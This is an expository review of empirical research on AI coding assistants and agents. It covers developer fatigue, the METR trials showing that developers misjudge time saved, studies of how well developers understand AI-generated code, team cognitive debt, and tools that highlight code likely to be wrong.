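Surveys and interviews cover longer periods, so fatigue has time to build up. In 2026, consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used the term "AI brain fry" for mental exhaustion caused by "the excessive use or supervision of artificial intelligence tools", a definition quoted in Slashdot's *Life With AI Causing Human Brain 'Fry'*. Because the definition includes the cause, workers who report brain fry are also attributing their exhaustion to AI. People can tell that they are exhausted, but they are less able to judge how they would feel in the same job without AI.

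The study covered workers in general, not only developers. The Harvard Business Review article about it, excerpted in beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), reports that some patterns of AI use drive fatigue while others can reduce burnout. It also says that some firms reward employees for how much AI they use, and that Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it assesses engineers. An engineer assessed this way could be tired from supervising agents, trying to raise the count, or both.

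One person interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) described two sources of extra work. They read AI output line by line because they were accountable for it. They also felt pressure to produce more, saying "now you can do more, so you feel like you need to do more". A single rating of exhaustion would combine the two.

The pressure needn't come from a manager. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes University of California, Berkeley, research at one American technology company. After adopting AI, employees took on more tasks and worked faster and longer, although the company hadn't required them to use it. Some wrote prompts during lunch and found their breaks less refreshing.

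A simple calculation shows why a survey can't separate these causes. Suppose a developer used to finish four tasks a day, each taking 10 units of effort:

| Situation | Effort per task | Tasks per day | Effort per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| The tool helps, and targets stay the same | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| The tool helps, but targets rise | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| The tool adds checking, and targets stay the same | 12 | 4 | 48 |

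Developers in the last two rows would be equally tired and might answer a survey identically, but one needs lower targets and the other a tool whose output is easier to check.

Questions about time spent checking AI output have a similar weakness. *Modeling Developer Burnout with GenAI Adoption* (2025) cites a report by the software company Harness in which 67% of developers said they spent more time debugging AI-generated code. Anyone who starts using AI to write code will spend more time debugging AI-generated code than before, so this result would indicate an added burden only if total debugging time had also risen, or if each finished feature needed more of it.

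Diaries like those at SAP come closer to measuring the tool's effect because developers rate each task separately, though someone tired from a crowded day may rate every task as harder. Fan and colleagues' experiment avoids rising targets by giving everyone the same tasks, but one session can't show how fatigue builds over months. An employer could combine the two approaches by introducing a tool to randomly chosen teams, keeping every team's targets fixed, and asking developers to rate both each task and each week.

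## Can developers tell whether the tool saves them time?

Before delegating a task, a developer has to predict whether the tool will save time. Developers who overestimate the gain will delegate tasks they could have done faster by hand, and those who underestimate it will do work that an agent could have finished sooner. They have trouble correcting these errors from experience because they normally do each task only once. Someone who spends two hours adding the cancellation feature with an agent never finds out how long it would have taken without one, so they can only guess whether the agent saved time.

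### METR's 2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how AI affected the time developers spent on tasks and how developers believed it affected that time. The researchers, who work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers who had contributed to open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

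Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none if they didn't expect AI to help. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. All the developers recorded their screens and logged their time, including time spent on revisions after a colleague's review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and the average task took two hours.

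Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI), where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. β is the difference in log(time) between tasks with and without AI that developers had expected to take equally long.

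Before the tasks, the developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, those averages work out as follows:

| | Minutes with AI | Difference from 100 minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the work | 76 | 24 fewer |
| Estimate after the study | 80 | 20 fewer |
| Measured | 119 | 19 more |

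If a task would take 100 minutes by hand but takes 119 with AI, a developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20% could be picturing an 80-minute task, which is 39 minutes too short. A developer who logged the task, however, knows that it took 119 minutes. To believe in the same 20% saving, they have to overestimate the time by hand, at about 149 minutes (119 ÷ 0.8) instead of 100.

The developers accurately reported how long their work took. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% by their logged times and 25% by the length of the recordings. They could also tell long tasks from short ones in advance, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the difference AI made. Each developer gave only one overall estimate afterwards, so the trial measures the average error and can't show whether they could identify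 the tasks on which AI had helped.

They also seem to have delegated too much to AI. A developer who cared only about speed and judged every task perfectly would never be slowed down by having the option of AI, because they would use it only when it helped. In the recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, developers left AI unused in only 16% of the tasks that allowed it. There was moderate evidence that AI slowed them down most on familiar kinds of task, where they needed it least. Some may have knowingly accepted slower work because it was easier, but that wouldn't explain why they believed AI made them faster.

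The slowdown is out of date, because models have improved a lot since early 2025. Becker and colleagues also warned at the time that the result might not apply to smaller projects or unfamiliar code. The developers' error in judging whether the tool saved them time is still relevant, since a better model doesn't make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken by hand.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

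METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The estimate for the original group went from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, wrongly describes it as essentially unchanged.

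Both intervals include zero, but METR considers it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates understate the speedup. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

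Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour each on five of them and six hours each on the other five, so it saves 35 of the 100 hours. If the developer holds back three of the tasks with the largest savings, the experiment includes only seven tasks, and the measured saving is 17 of 70 hours, or 24%. The coin flip can't correct this, because it applies only to the tasks developers submit.

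This argument assumes that the developers correctly predicted which tasks AI would shorten, and the 2025 trial is a reason to doubt such predictions. However, in a reanalysis of the new data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. Developers may therefore have some sense of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

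Agents also made time harder to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, then struggled to say how long the delegated task had taken. Others submitted tasks but didn't finish them when the coin flip ruled out AI, including one who completed none of those tasks.

METR's February report doesn't compare the new measurements with what developers believed afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the 39-point gap has narrowed. METR's later survey doesn't show this either, because nobody timed the respondents' work. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. According to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed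 responded.

An AI tool can speed up a task by more than it increases the value of a developer's work. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, which is a tenfold speedup. If the researcher would never have spent more than two hours on it, the dashboard is worth about two hours of work, so the gain in value is only twofold. A developer who thinks mainly of the ten hours will overestimate how much the tool has helped.

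Companies' internal surveys have the same limitation as METR's. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that Anthropic's engineers put their own productivity gain at 50%. They may well be right, but the figure is their own estimate and still needs checking against a measurement.

### Logs from some developers, opinions from others

Researchers can test whether people judge themselves accurately only if they have a belief and a measurement of the same thing from the same people. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used two years of activity logs from 800 users of JetBrains code editors. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024, and half had never used it. It also surveyed 62 professional developers who used AI, but they were not the people in the logs.

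The table compares the two sources. Each trend is the average change from one month to the next.

| What the logs count | Trend among AI users | Trend among non-users | What survey respondents reported since adopting AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed characters | +587 | +75 | 82% more productive |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edit their code more often, 50% no change |
| Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% use more outside code, 19% less |
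| Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switch context more, 21% less |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% better code quality, 10% worse |

JetBrains' own summary, *Understanding AI's Impact on Developer Workflows* (2026), concludes that developers are largely unaware of the changes in their behaviour. That is plausible for window switching. After a year, an AI user would return to the editor about 77 more times a month (6.4 × 12), or roughly four more times per working day, which is easy to miss. But because different people answered the survey, the 53% who noticed no change in context switching may have been right about their own work.

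The logs and the survey questions also measure different things. Developers can type more without being more productive, and 57% of respondents said they spent less time coding. A developer asked about editing might think of the share of code they rewrite, while the logs count every deletion. AI users made about 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for non-users, a much smaller difference than in the raw trends.

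The logs also cannot show that AI caused the trends. AI users were more active in general, and because of the selection criteria, they used the assistant only in the last months of the two-year period. Some "non-users" may also have used a chatbot in their browser. Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe the logs and the survey as complementary, not as two measurements of the same thing.

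For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025, but recorded only their perceptions. They asked whether the engineers "feel" they spend more or less time on each activity, and 82% reported spending less on writing code. They also asked how the engineers' productivity had changed, deliberately leaving "productivity" undefined.

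Answers from the same people six months apart can show whether a belief lasts, but a lasting belief can still be wrong. Both rounds also excluded anyone who wasn't currently using an AI assistant. An engineer who had given up on the tools because they were slow would drop out of the second round, which would make the remaining answers more favourable.

Burelli and colleagues came closer to testing self-judgement. Their study in Bari and Copenhagen was a registered report, meaning that reviewers accepted the plan before data collection. Sixty computer science students each did one 20-minute Java task with ChatGPT and another without AI. The researchers had planned to compare completion times, but every student used the full 20 minutes on both tasks, so the experiment can't show whether AI saved time or whether students could tell.

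Burelli and colleagues compare students' ratings of their own performance with how correct their code was. Students who rated themselves highly had about three times the odds of an above-median score in the task without AI, but the estimates imply only about 1.4 times the odds in the task with AI. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and they conclude that developers can still assess their own performance accurately when they use AI. That conclusion is too strong, because 60 students may be too few to detect a real decline.

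### Why a slower tool might feel faster

Before they started, the developers in METR's trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, so the trial didn't create their belief that it helps. Thirty-four economists and 54 machine-learning experts, who did none of the tasks, predicted even larger savings of 39% and 38% respectively. After doing the work, the developers lowered their own estimate only to 20%. It is unclear why doing the tasks corrected their belief so little.

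Developers may **mistake less effort for less time**. One developer in Becker and colleagues' study said that work with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they evidently valued something about it. Burelli and colleagues found changes in brain activity and blinking that suggest lower mental engagement during work with AI, though the effects were small. White and colleagues' reaction-time test instead suggested a higher mental load.

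Neither experiment measured how long the work had felt, so the link between effort and perceived time remains untested. Vella and Blincoe's survey gives some reason to doubt it. Their respondents remained positive about productivity even as their experience of cognitive load and uninterrupted concentration got worse. If people felt productive mainly because the work felt easy, one would expect them to have felt less productive too.

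Developers might also **leave out the time they spend waiting** when they estimate how long a task took. Becker and colleagues' recordings make this unlikely to be the main reason developers misjudged their time in the 2025 trial. When developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for it, or roughly five minutes of a 119-minute task. A developer who forgot all of that waiting would still remember 114 minutes of work, more than the 100 minutes the task would have taken without AI.

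Waiting could matter much more with agents. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, successful participants spent about half as much of their own time with an agent as with Copilot, but the total time was no shorter. Someone who counted only their own time would think the agent had cut the time for the task by about half. The researchers didn't ask participants to estimate the times, so we don't know whether they made this mistake.

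A third explanation is that **successes are easier to remember**. One METR developer estimated that AI had saved three hours on an unfamiliar tool, while another lost at least an hour before discarding the AI's code. Suppose AI saves an hour on one task and adds ten minutes to each of nine others. The developer has lost half an hour overall but may remember mainly the hour saved. None of these studies tested this explanation. Researchers could test it by asking developers to estimate the time saved or lost after each task and again several weeks later, to see whether they forget small losses faster than large gains.

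### What to measure instead

A developer can run a small version of METR's trial. Before starting a task, they write down what counts as finished and how long they think it would take by hand, then flip a coin to decide whether to use AI. They log the time until the code is merged, including waiting, review and repairs. Suppose tasks estimated at ten hours took nine with AI, and other tasks estimated at ten hours took 11 by hand. Dividing the two ratios (0.9 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.82) corrects for the developer's habit of underestimating and shows that AI cut the time by about 18%.

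A single developer would have to time many tasks to get a clear answer. Even with 246 tasks, METR's interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. If tasks vary as much as they did in that trial, a developer who timed 40 could find no difference when the true effect was anywhere from 32% less time to 47% more. Ten developers timing 25 tasks each would match METR's precision, so a team is better placed to measure this.

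The team would also face METR's problem of people refusing to give up AI. One solution is to flip the coin only for tasks where the developer is unsure whether AI will help. That won't measure the average benefit of AI, but it will help with the decisions that are in doubt. Occasionally including tasks where the choice seems obvious would test whether the developer's confidence is justified. Developers can also write down how much time they think AI saved before they look at the results, so the team could check their judgement as well as the tool.

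Timing individual tasks works poorly when a developer runs several agents at once. METR suggests randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI, although this detects effects less reliably and makes it even harder to recruit people who depend on the tools. A team could instead randomly choose which weeks to work with AI and agree on a list of tasks for each week in advance, then compare how much of the list it finishes with and without AI. It would have to keep agents from working ahead on tasks meant for the weeks without AI.

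Counts of lines, pull requests or accepted suggestions on a usage dashboard are poor measures of time saved. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can make code longer and that developers can split the same work into more pull requests. Measurements should also include other people's time, because a developer can be right about saving an hour and not know that a colleague spent two hours reviewing the result. *Vibe Coding* describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. These trends don't prove that AI caused the extra problems.

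## Do developers still understand the code they ship?

Developers who generate code may only be postponing the work of understanding it. Someone has to understand the code when it breaks or needs a new feature, and Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) warn in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that this can take more time than the tool saved.

Understanding also helps a developer check the program. People who write code by hand build a mental model of what each part does and why, and they can compare the program's behavior with that model. For example, a developer who wrote the cancellation feature knows that cancelled bookings stay in the database, so if the room use in a report looks too high, they can guess the cause. If they had accepted the feature from an agent without reading it, they would lack this model, and they may not notice, because a program can work well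 even if its developer can't explain it.

Understanding a particular program is different from being skilled at programming. An expert may know nothing about a booking system that an agent wrote overnight, and a beginner may know every line of a small program without being able to write another. AI tools could affect one without affecting the other, so researchers need to test understanding and skill separately.

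### What 54 students knew about their own game

For *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. They randomly assigned each student either a coding agent that edited the student's files or a chatbot that couldn't see the code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines. Students with the chatbot had to write most of the game themselves. Afterwards, each student answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions.

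Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they knew less about the code:

| Question | Correct with the agent | Correct with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

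Students with the agent averaged about 67% across the four kinds of question, compared with about 84% for the other group. They did little better than chance at recognizing their own code, but this is mostly a matter of memory, and a developer could manage without it. Not knowing what a function is for is more serious. The groups were equally good at predicting the effect of a change, which is probably what a developer needs most when editing or debugging. However, Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prediction questions may have been too easy. Each student also answered only three of them, so the experiment could have missed a gap of more than ten points.

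Because students were randomly assigned to the agent or the comparison group, it is reasonable to conclude that the agent caused both the better games and the poorer comprehension. However, the comparison group used a deliberately limited chatbot rather than an ordinary chat assistant or no AI. Students with the agent also had more code to remember (about 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83) and had spent less time on it.

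The students then had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time all using the limited chatbot. Those who had built their game with the agent scored 3.8 points higher out of 100, but the confidence interval ran from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. Balepur and colleagues explain this unclear result by two effects that roughly cancel out. In their statistical model, starting with a better game added 17.7 points, poorer comprehension subtracted 20.4, and other effects of having used the agent added 6.5 (17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8).

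The explanation is plausible, but this part of the result is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign comprehension. Students who are good at web development would tend to do well on both the questions and the extension. The model adjusts for skill, but only as measured by a 12-question test.

That test also showed that when a student builds a game with an agent, a teacher or employer can't tell from the game alone whether the student could explain its code. More skilled students built better games in the chatbot group, but skill made no clear difference in the agent group because nearly everyone's game was good. In both groups, though, more skilled students understood their code better, just as more skilled programmers fixed more silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

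### Pasted prompts and automatic acceptance

Comprehension also varied with how students used the agent. Those who rephrased requirements in technical terms, for example by naming the page element to change, averaged 74% on the questions, while those who pasted requirements from the instructions averaged 65%. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time averaged 78%, compared with 62% for those who sent another prompt, which accepted the edits automatically.

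These are correlations from small, overlapping groups. Of the 27 students with the agent, 25 pasted requirements at some point, so the figure for pasting is close to the average for everyone. Only seven students accepted edits file by file and six let them through automatically, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on the skill test (71% compared with 60%). The pattern held when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for skill, but understanding may still have led to the better prompts, since a student has to know the code to name the right element. Students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%, perhaps because they asked when they were already lost.

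### When the code is still on the screen

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues ran experiments with 69 people, 14 of them professional developers. Each participant did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. After each task, they answered questions that a language model had written about their code. They couldn't use AI to answer, but they could reread the code, as developers usually can at work.

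Participants finished much more with AI, with a median completeness score of 84 out of 100, compared with 35 without it. But their median share of correct answers to comprehension questions was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for the task and the participant's background, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated an average loss of about 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 11. They call this a loss of "code ownership", but they measured comprehension just after the task, not whether people took responsibility for the code later. The true loss could be larger, because many participants got every question right without AI and couldn't have scored higher. However, programs written with AI did more, so there was more to explain.

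The loss varied widely. Undergraduates averaged 82% with AI and 85% without. On a task that asked master's students to write a set of tests from scratch, the averages were 55% with AI and 93% without. AI also helped most with finishing that task, which suggests that people learn least about their code when the tool does most of the work. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from only 12 master's students at one university.

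The 6-point loss is much smaller than the 17-point loss in Balepur and colleagues' experiment. Being able to reread the code may explain part of the difference. Participants switched between files more often while answering questions about code they had written with AI, which would make sense if they were looking up what they didn't remember. But the two studies also used different tasks, tools and questions.

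Oertel and colleagues used a test closer to debugging. Their 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model. The experimenter then planted errors in both, such as a reversed condition, and participants tried to find them. They found 11% more errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20% faster. Those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task understood significantly less, but participants had chosen for themselves how to work. They could also reread each short method in full, which developers can rarely do with a whole system.

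Some experiments have found no clear loss. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 participants understood code about equally well with and without AI. They also cite a study of 15 people by Qiao and colleagues, in which Copilot helped people change an existing program but didn't improve their understanding of it. Experiments this small could easily miss a loss of 6 points.

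### Noticing what one doesn't understand

Poor understanding is less dangerous if developers recognize it, because they can reread the code or ask for help. Early research on beginners was discouraging. For *The Widening Gap*, Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024) watched 21 students in an introductory course write a short C++ program with Copilot and ChatGPT. The students thought aloud while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. All but one finished, though about half struggled.

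The struggling students had metacognitive difficulties that researchers had already seen in beginners working without AI, such as refusing to give up a wrong solution because it seemed nearly done. Prather and colleagues also identified three new difficulties. Constant suggestions interrupted some students' thinking, wrong suggestions misled others, and some had fallen behind in the course without realizing it. One student described using ChatGPT "more like a personal tutor than an answer solver", then copied its code, asked the researcher "How does a loop stop?", and eventually had a program that passed every test.

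Prather and colleagues conclude that struggling students finished with an "illusion of competence". They inferred this from what students said and did, without comparing each student's confidence with a test of their understanding. Balepur and colleagues made that comparison with more experienced students, and the result was more encouraging. Students who used the agent rated their understanding lower than students who used the chatbot did. Across both groups, these ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores.

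Some of that self-knowledge may be general. A student can correctly reason "the agent wrote this, so I don't know it well" without knowing which function they have misunderstood. A developer needs that specific knowledge to decide what to reread.

People also don't always act on what they notice. One student rarely reviewed the agent's changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run", and students with the agent still preferred it for new tasks. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the student noticed the problem (monitoring) but didn't change their behavior in response (control). This was defensible for a game that nobody would use again, but it would be less defensible for a system the student had to maintain.

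### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz about the library without AI.

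The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

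The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. They hadn't planned this analysis, but it suggests that a developer who avoids errors while learning a library may be less able to recognize them in an agent's work later.

Using screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI users into six patterns:

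| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
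| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who were keen to learn might have scored well with any tool, so these scores don't show that asking for explanations prevents AI from harming learning. Anthropic says the analysis doesn't establish a causal link. Showing that engagement helps would require an experiment that changes how people use the assistant, not just whether they have it.

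Research outside programming also suggests that the harm isn't inevitable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised people's scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain remained after a week. The gain went mainly to people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, using AI made people perform worse later without it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the task, so their result doesn't show how much either group would have remembered a week later.

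### Can someone else take over the code?

A developer's poor understanding would matter less if colleagues could easily take over the code. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could in *Echoes of AI*, an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, different developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

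The new developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it. Times varied so widely that a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.56). For code by developers who used AI habitually, Borg and colleagues estimated that the next developer needed 12% less time, with an interval from 45% less to 32% more. The experiment therefore gives no sign that AI-assisted code is harder to take over, though it can't rule out a substantial slowdown. It took place in late 2024, and none of the developers handed the whole task to an agent.

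These findings are compatible with a loss of understanding among people who generate code. The new developers had to build a mental model from scratch in either case, so the experiment measured how easily a stranger could work with the code. Suppose a stranger needs 150 minutes to extend a feature, whether it was written by hand or generated. Its author might need only 90 minutes after writing it by hand, but 130 after generating it. The code is equally maintainable for a stranger, but the author who generated it has lost most of the advantage of knowing the code. This loss matters more in a company where people maintain their own code than in one where staff often change.

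### Cognitive debt

Programmers use "technical debt" for messy code that makes later changes harder. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey also describes "intent debt", which builds up when a team doesn't write down its goals and the reasons for its decisions. Other researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean one person's poor understanding or reduced mental effort, so evidence about one kind of cognitive debt doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

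A team's members must together know enough about a system to change it safely, though no one needs to understand all of it. Storey argues that AI can weaken this shared knowledge because people accept code without the effort that used to teach them how it works. Accepting code this way differs from deliberately giving a tool a limited job, such as checking spelling.

A small loss of understanding for each developer could become a larger one for the team. Suppose four developers share a system with 20 parts. Each part has one author, who has a 90% chance of understanding it well, and each of the other three developers has a 20% chance. The chance that nobody understands a given part well is 0.1 × 0.8³, or about 5%, so the team would expect about one such part. If AI lowers the author's chance to 60%, the result rises to 0.4 × 0.8³, or about 20%, which is about four parts. This assumes that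 the developers' chances are independent and that nobody explains the code to the others. Code reviews and walkthroughs could prevent much of the loss.

The direct evidence for cognitive debt in teams is thin. Storey's main example is a student team building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking unrelated features. The students blamed messy code, but nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together. Student teams also had this kind of trouble before AI, and Storey had no comparison group. Storey's warning signs, such as changes with unexpected effects and reliance on one person who knows the system, are also familiar from older projects.

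Practitioners recognize the description. Willison (2026) reports getting lost in his own projects after prompting AI to write entire features and not reviewing the code. Each new feature became harder to reason about, until he could no longer decide confidently what to do next. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects software engineers' discussions of similar problems. Such accounts can help researchers decide what to measure, but they can't show how common the problem is or whether AI caused it. The comprehension experiments support only the first step of Storey's argument, that individuals often know less about code they generate with AI. None followed a team for months to see whether these gaps in understanding accumulate.

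*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, better agents could reduce the debt even if developers learned nothing, because people need to understand less of a program when an agent can reliably repair it. Willison likewise sees little need to study simple code that fetches and displays data, but worries when the core of an application becomes a black box.

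## Can a tool show developers which code to doubt?

Developers can't check everything thoroughly, and *Looks Fine to Me* found that their confidence was a poor guide to which solutions needed another look. A tool could help by marking the code most likely to be wrong. Whether marked code is worth checking depends on how long the check takes and how much harm a missed error could do.

### When a check is worth the time

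One simple, illustrative rule is to check code whenever p × d × L > c. Here p is the chance that the code contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the time lost if the error is missed and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and a missed error wastes 60. If the check always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when p is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. If it finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to about 17%.

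Suppose a tool writes 20 functions, two of them wrong, and the developer's checks find half of all errors. Each function has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is below the 17% needed to make checking worthwhile. If the tool marks four functions and one of them is wrong, the chance of an error is 25% among the marked functions and about 6% among the rest, so the marked ones are worth checking. Random marks would leave the chance at 10% in both groups and only waste the developer's time.

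A useful warning must therefore give the developer accurate information about p. It can also make the check quicker or more likely to succeed by pointing to a particular line or problem.

### Why an unlikely token need not be a wrong one

A language model writes code in tokens, which are words, symbols or pieces of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the code so far, and the tool picks one. Because the model already calculates these probabilities, highlighting the unlikely tokens takes almost no extra computation, although many companies don't let outsiders see the probabilities.

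These probabilities describe which token is likely to come next, not whether the program will do what the developer wants. In the room-booking function, a model might assign probabilities of 40% to "merged", 30% to "result" and 20% to "blocks" as names for the list of merged blocks, though none of them would be an error. It might also assign 99% to "less than" in the comparison because most similar programs use it, even though it is wrong here because this office wants touching bookings merged. A tool that highlights unlikely tokens would highlight the harmless name but miss the wrong comparison.

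### A test of two kinds of highlighting

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared highlighting tokens that had a low generation probability with highlighting tokens that programmers were likely to edit. To identify the likely edits, they had nine programmers repair code from Codex, six per task, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. Thirty other programmers then each did three short Python tasks, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. Everyone who did a given task got the same code, which contained errors.

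| | No highlights | Unlikely tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Programmers who ranked this version first | 9 | 8 | 13 |

When the tool highlighted code that people were likely to edit, they worked faster than when it highlighted unlikely tokens, and they added less code than they did without highlights. They also found these highlights more useful, though only "neutral" on average. The differences in tests passed and in overall ranking could be due to chance. Highlighting unlikely tokens had no detectable benefit over plain code.

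People were selective about which highlighted tokens they edited. They left 54% of the likely-edit tokens unchanged without highlights and 35% with them. For the unlikely tokens, the highlights made almost no difference (77% unchanged without them and 74% with them).

This was a best case, because the highlights came from people who had already fixed the same code. A real tool would have to learn from logs of programmers' edits to other code, and errors that programmers routinely miss would never appear in those logs. For example, a tool that learned from the edits made by participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would leave the merged back-to-back classes unmarked, because almost nobody fixed that error.

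Highlights also can't mark missing code. In one task, deleting a highlighted zero was enough to pass the tests, but the program still failed in a case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with likely-edit highlights submitted that version, about the same share as in the other groups. Several participants said they took a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. That habit would be dangerous with the cancellation feature, where the most likely error is a missing check on who may cancel.

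The result is from 2023 and concerns single completions by a 2022 model. More than half of the participants had never used an AI completion tool.

### Highlighting decisions and showing the alternatives

A newer test is more encouraging. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a code completion tool that examines the other tokens the model could have chosen. The tool uses a second model to assess whether each alternative would change what the program does, and it gives little weight to changes of style, such as a different variable name. It highlights a handful of important choices, and the programmer can open a list of alternatives with short explanations. Where the code stores a password, for example, the list might offer stronger ways to hash it.

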